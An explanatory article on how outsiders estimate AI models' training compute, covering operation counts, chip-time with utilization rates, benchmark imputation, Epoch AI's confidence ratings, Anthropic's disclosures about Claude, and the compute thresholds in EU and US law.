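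Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer on eight P100 chips for 3.5 days and assumed a speed of 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. At full utilization this gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, the figure in their paper. At 40% utilization it gives 9.2 × 10^18, almost exactly the corrected operation count. At the 30% that the 2022 report recommends for language models, it gives 6.9 × 10^18. That is within about 1% of the report's own mistaken count of 6.97 × 10^18, so a cross-check at the recommended rate would have seemed to confirm the error.

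Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.8 million H100-hours. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the chip-time estimate is 13% below the operation count. At the 38% to 43% utilization that Meta reported, the estimate is 10% to 24% above the operation count, likely because the chip-hours include interruptions that the reported utilization excludes, as with Beam.

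DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how newer number formats complicate the method. It has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens over 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speeds as the H100. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit formats. An estimator who followed the instructions literally would use the FP8 peak and get 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.7 times the operation count. The 16-bit peak gives a better estimate, even though most of the work was in FP8, because the usual utilization rates come from 16-bit training and DeepSeek's run did not get the full benefit of the faster format.

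*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 6 million GH200 chip-hours. The GH200 has about the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. The two methods' estimates agree within 2%, and the developers' figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP is slightly above both. The developers also say the chip-hours are an underestimate, so utilization over the whole project was lower than the table implies.

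Beam is the outlier. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, its operation count is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while chip time at 30% utilization gives 2.3 times as much. At 50%, the top of Epoch's current range, the estimate would be almost four times too high. An outsider who knew only the number of racks would also overestimate the number of chips by an eighth, because Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares.

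Assuming 30% utilization gives an estimate within a factor of 1.4 of the operation count for every model in the table except Beam. That is a good result for such a simple rule, but it rests on five models from unusually open developers. Beam shows that even a well-funded developer can fall far below the usual utilization range when training a sparse model on new hardware.

### What agreement can and cannot show

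The two methods mostly use different inputs, so comparing their results is a good way to catch large mistakes. A comparison would have exposed the error in the old convolution formula, which was off by a factor of several thousand, and the use of total instead of active parameters for Kimi K2. It also exposes the wrong number format for Image GPT. It is much less useful for errors below a factor of about two, because the person making the estimate can usually find a plausible utilization rate that makes the two results agree.

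A utilization rate from the developer does not always make the test stronger, because developers calculate model FLOPs utilization from the number of operations per token. Multiplying it by chip time and peak speed therefore largely gives back the developer's own operation count. For Beam, 18% utilization over 77% of the time yields 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 9% of the count. This agreement shows that Reflection's figures for tokens, chips and time are consistent, but an error in the number of active parameters would change both results by the same factor.

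Both methods can also miss the same stage of training. The figures for Beam cover only pretraining. Reflection then used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. Applying the 30% rule to all 10,500 chips would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the pretraining count. That is almost certainly too high, because four to five chips generated the model's attempts for every chip that updated it, and chips usually spend more of their time waiting for data from memory when generating text than when training.

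## Estimating models whose makers disclose little

Both methods in the 2022 report need information from the developer. OpenAI published none of this information for GPT-4 in March 2023, and most makers of leading closed models have since disclosed just as little. Epoch AI therefore added a third method, benchmark imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch also rates how far off each of its estimates might be.

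### Benchmark imputation

Test scores generally rise with training compute, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. Epoch AI collects models with known compute and known scores, and fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) for each benchmark. The simplest such curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₁₀ C − m)))

C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which models score 50%, and b sets the steepness. To estimate the compute of an undisclosed model, Epoch reads the curve backwards, from score to compute:

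log₁₀ C = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / b

If models reach 50% on some test at 10^25 FLOP and b is 2, a model that scores 73% gets an estimate of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Small differences in score matter much more near the top of the curve. In this example, a rise from 50% to 52% increases the estimate by 10%, while a rise from 95% to 97% increases it by 85%. Tests that the leading models have nearly solved are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

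Epoch takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks and combines it with any evidence about the developer's hardware. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, lists 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an estimate Epoch based on test scores and guesses about the chips.

To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, refitted the curves and estimated the missing values. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a true value of 3.0 × 10^24. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. This check can only cover models with known compute, and the closed models for which the method is needed may differ from them.

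### Why efficient models get inflated estimates

Benchmark imputation assumes that the undisclosed model needs as much compute as the reference models to reach a given score. If it needs only a third as much, for example, the estimate will be three times too high. This may explain the large error for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model that took little compute to train for its performance.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that better methods make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, using reference models six months older than the undisclosed model would make its compute estimate about 2.4 times too high, and using models a year older would make it six times too high. Using the same reference models year after year would also distort the trend, making fivefold annual growth in training compute look like thirtyfold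 growth.

When Epoch estimated the leading models of 2024, it tried to limit this bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores depend partly on compute used after training. Epoch said only that training them probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

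### Confidence ratings and the GPT-4 estimate

Epoch rates its database entries Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. An entry is Confident if the developer reported the figures or if the only guess is an ordinary utilization rate, though for Beam, an assumed rate of 50% would have been off by more than a factor of three. Entries with a larger ambiguity, such as MedBERT's unknown number format, are Likely. Entries that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs are usually Speculative. Each entry has a single rating, based on the least certain of its compute, parameter and dataset size figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the rating implies.

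With efficiency rising sixfold a year, reference models about seven months out of date would be enough to push an imputed estimate out of the Confident band. Reference models nearly two years out of date would push it out of the Speculative band too.

Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch used the chip-time method, but took the inputs from secondhand reports that OpenAI has not verified. The database lists 25,000 A100 chips, which at 30% to 50% utilization would need 2 to 3.5 months to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a plausible length for a training run. Epoch's detailed calculation gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, while the Speculative rating allows anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The narrower interval is the better guide if the secondhand reports are roughly right.

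### What Anthropic has disclosed

In a note added to an article in March 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also told him that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger.

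Estimators can convert a cost into compute by assuming a price for chip time. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. Epoch used Anthropic's comments on cost to estimate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The estimate agrees with what Anthropic told Mollick, but this agreement doesn't test Epoch's methods, because the estimate was itself based on Anthropic's comments.

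Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a somewhat better test. Epoch estimated from benchmark scores that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The two figures are compatible, but the cost is too vague to show whether Epoch's estimate is off by a factor of two.

Epoch's values for five Claude models are:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main basis | Rating | Band implied by the rating |
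|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative | 5.2 × 10^23 to 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost | Likely | 3.4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier models | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |
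| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 |

Anthropic disclosed more on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic also stated in the post that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

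Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, so it has no entries to compare directly with the 2026 ceiling. The ceiling would be a weak test anyway, because all five bands in the table include 10^26 FLOP, and a Speculative estimate would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP to conflict with a ceiling of 10^26.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so the disclosure shows the direction of the error better than its size. If an outsider had estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a model that used 9 × 10^25, the estimate would be about twice the true figure, which is an ordinary error. If the model had used 10^25, the estimate would be 20 times the true figure. Anthropic also placed only "most" models below the ceiling, so some may have exceeded it.

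The disclosure doesn't cast doubt on the formulas either, since someone who knew a model's active parameters and training tokens could still have calculated its compute. Outsiders had to guess these inputs, and some of the guesses were evidently too high. Anthropic's efficiency may be one reason. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. If so, curves fitted to other developers' models would overestimate Claude's compute even when all the models were equally recent.

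### How one independent estimate changed

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind on LessWrong, revised one of them after the disclosure. The revision appears in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about what Anthropic had said. It concerns the Claude Opus 4 series, some of whose members Nesov now thinks used less than 10^26 FLOP:

| Guessed input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
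| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The number of training tokens is the number of active parameters times the tokens per parameter, so the usual shortcut becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × tokens per parameter × (active parameters)²

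The old guesses give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the new ones 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate, and the smaller model roughly halves it again. The hardware guesses fell by the same factor, because Nesov halved the number of chips and an H100 runs half as fast in BF16 as in FP8.

The utilization rate in the table is for serving users, and it affects the estimate indirectly. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from the price Anthropic charges for its output. A smaller model costs less to run, so it fits the same price and profit margin only if the chips run less efficiently than Nesov had assumed.

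The ceiling alone cannot determine so many unknowns, because a different mixture of changes would fit it equally well. Nesov presents the new values as guesses. Nesov thinks the disclosure is compatible with Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The revision also lowered Nesov's forecast for the large model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27.

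### Reinforcement learning and other uncounted compute

Even a correct pretraining figure may now leave out much of a model's total training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts pretraining at 90% to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, especially to teach models to reason. Epoch estimated that compute for this reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. Beam, for example, used more than twice as many chip-days for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling includes reinforcement learning, as McCandlish clarified, so pretraining alone took less than the ceiling allows. An outsider's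 pretraining estimate that exceeded the ceiling was therefore too high by more than the excess.

Adding all the compute together creates another problem, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than a FLOP of pretraining. For example, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71% with a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch also compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%, although part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

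Reinforcement learning therefore makes a count of pretraining operations too low, because the count leaves out the extra compute. It tends to make estimates from benchmark imputation too high, because the method treats improvements in test scores that took little compute as evidence of much more.

Epoch adds pretraining and post-training compute without weighting either, and leaves out the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, that compute came to about 25% of the compute used for pretraining, an unusually high share. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, raises a similar question, since the small model benefits from compute that its developer used on the large one. Users of Epoch's database can separate some of these cases. The version that DataHub hosts, last updated in March 2026, has columns for post-training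 compute and estimation method. Researchers studying how test scores depend on compute can use the second column to exclude imputed values, which would make their analysis circular.

### Legal thresholds

In 2022, a commenter on Epoch's report guessed that its estimates would be accurate within a factor of two. The guess was about right for developers that publish their inputs, because the chip-time method came within a factor of 1.4 of the operation count for four of the five models compared earlier. It was too optimistic for closed models, since benchmark imputation was off by more than a factor of two on average in Epoch's own check, and Nesov's estimate changed by a factor of four.

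How much an estimation error matters depends on how the estimates are used. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the estimated growth rate, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a fixed legal threshold.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above the European threshold, and Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 had reached it.

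Inflection-2.5, a 2024 chatbot model, shows how an error in one model's compute estimate can carry over to another's. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch's current estimate for GPT-4 puts that at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while the 3 × 10^25 it published in 2023 would put it at 1.2 × 10^25, just over. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, assuming that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

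Claude Opus 4 is just as hard to place against the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since Epoch thought its compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. There is little doubt that xAI's Grok-3 exceeds the threshold. Epoch puts its compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it rates Confident, and the true figure would still be above 10^26 if that estimate were three times too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the real number may be lower, at least if other leading developers have also used smaller training runs.

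Accurate figures would not solve every problem with the thresholds. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Compute still has practical advantages for regulators. The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that developers can estimate it before training begins and that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify it without learning a model's design.

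The laws also do not have to rely on outsiders' estimates, because developers know their own inputs. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways for developers to calculate compute, a hardware-based approach and an architecture-based approach, which correspond to the chip-time method and operation counting. Developers may use either, with an error margin of 30%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. By comparison, Epoch's best rating, Confident, allows an error of a factor of three. Developers also have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Epoch leaves out, so the legal total for a model can be higher than the one in Epoch's database even if both are accurate.
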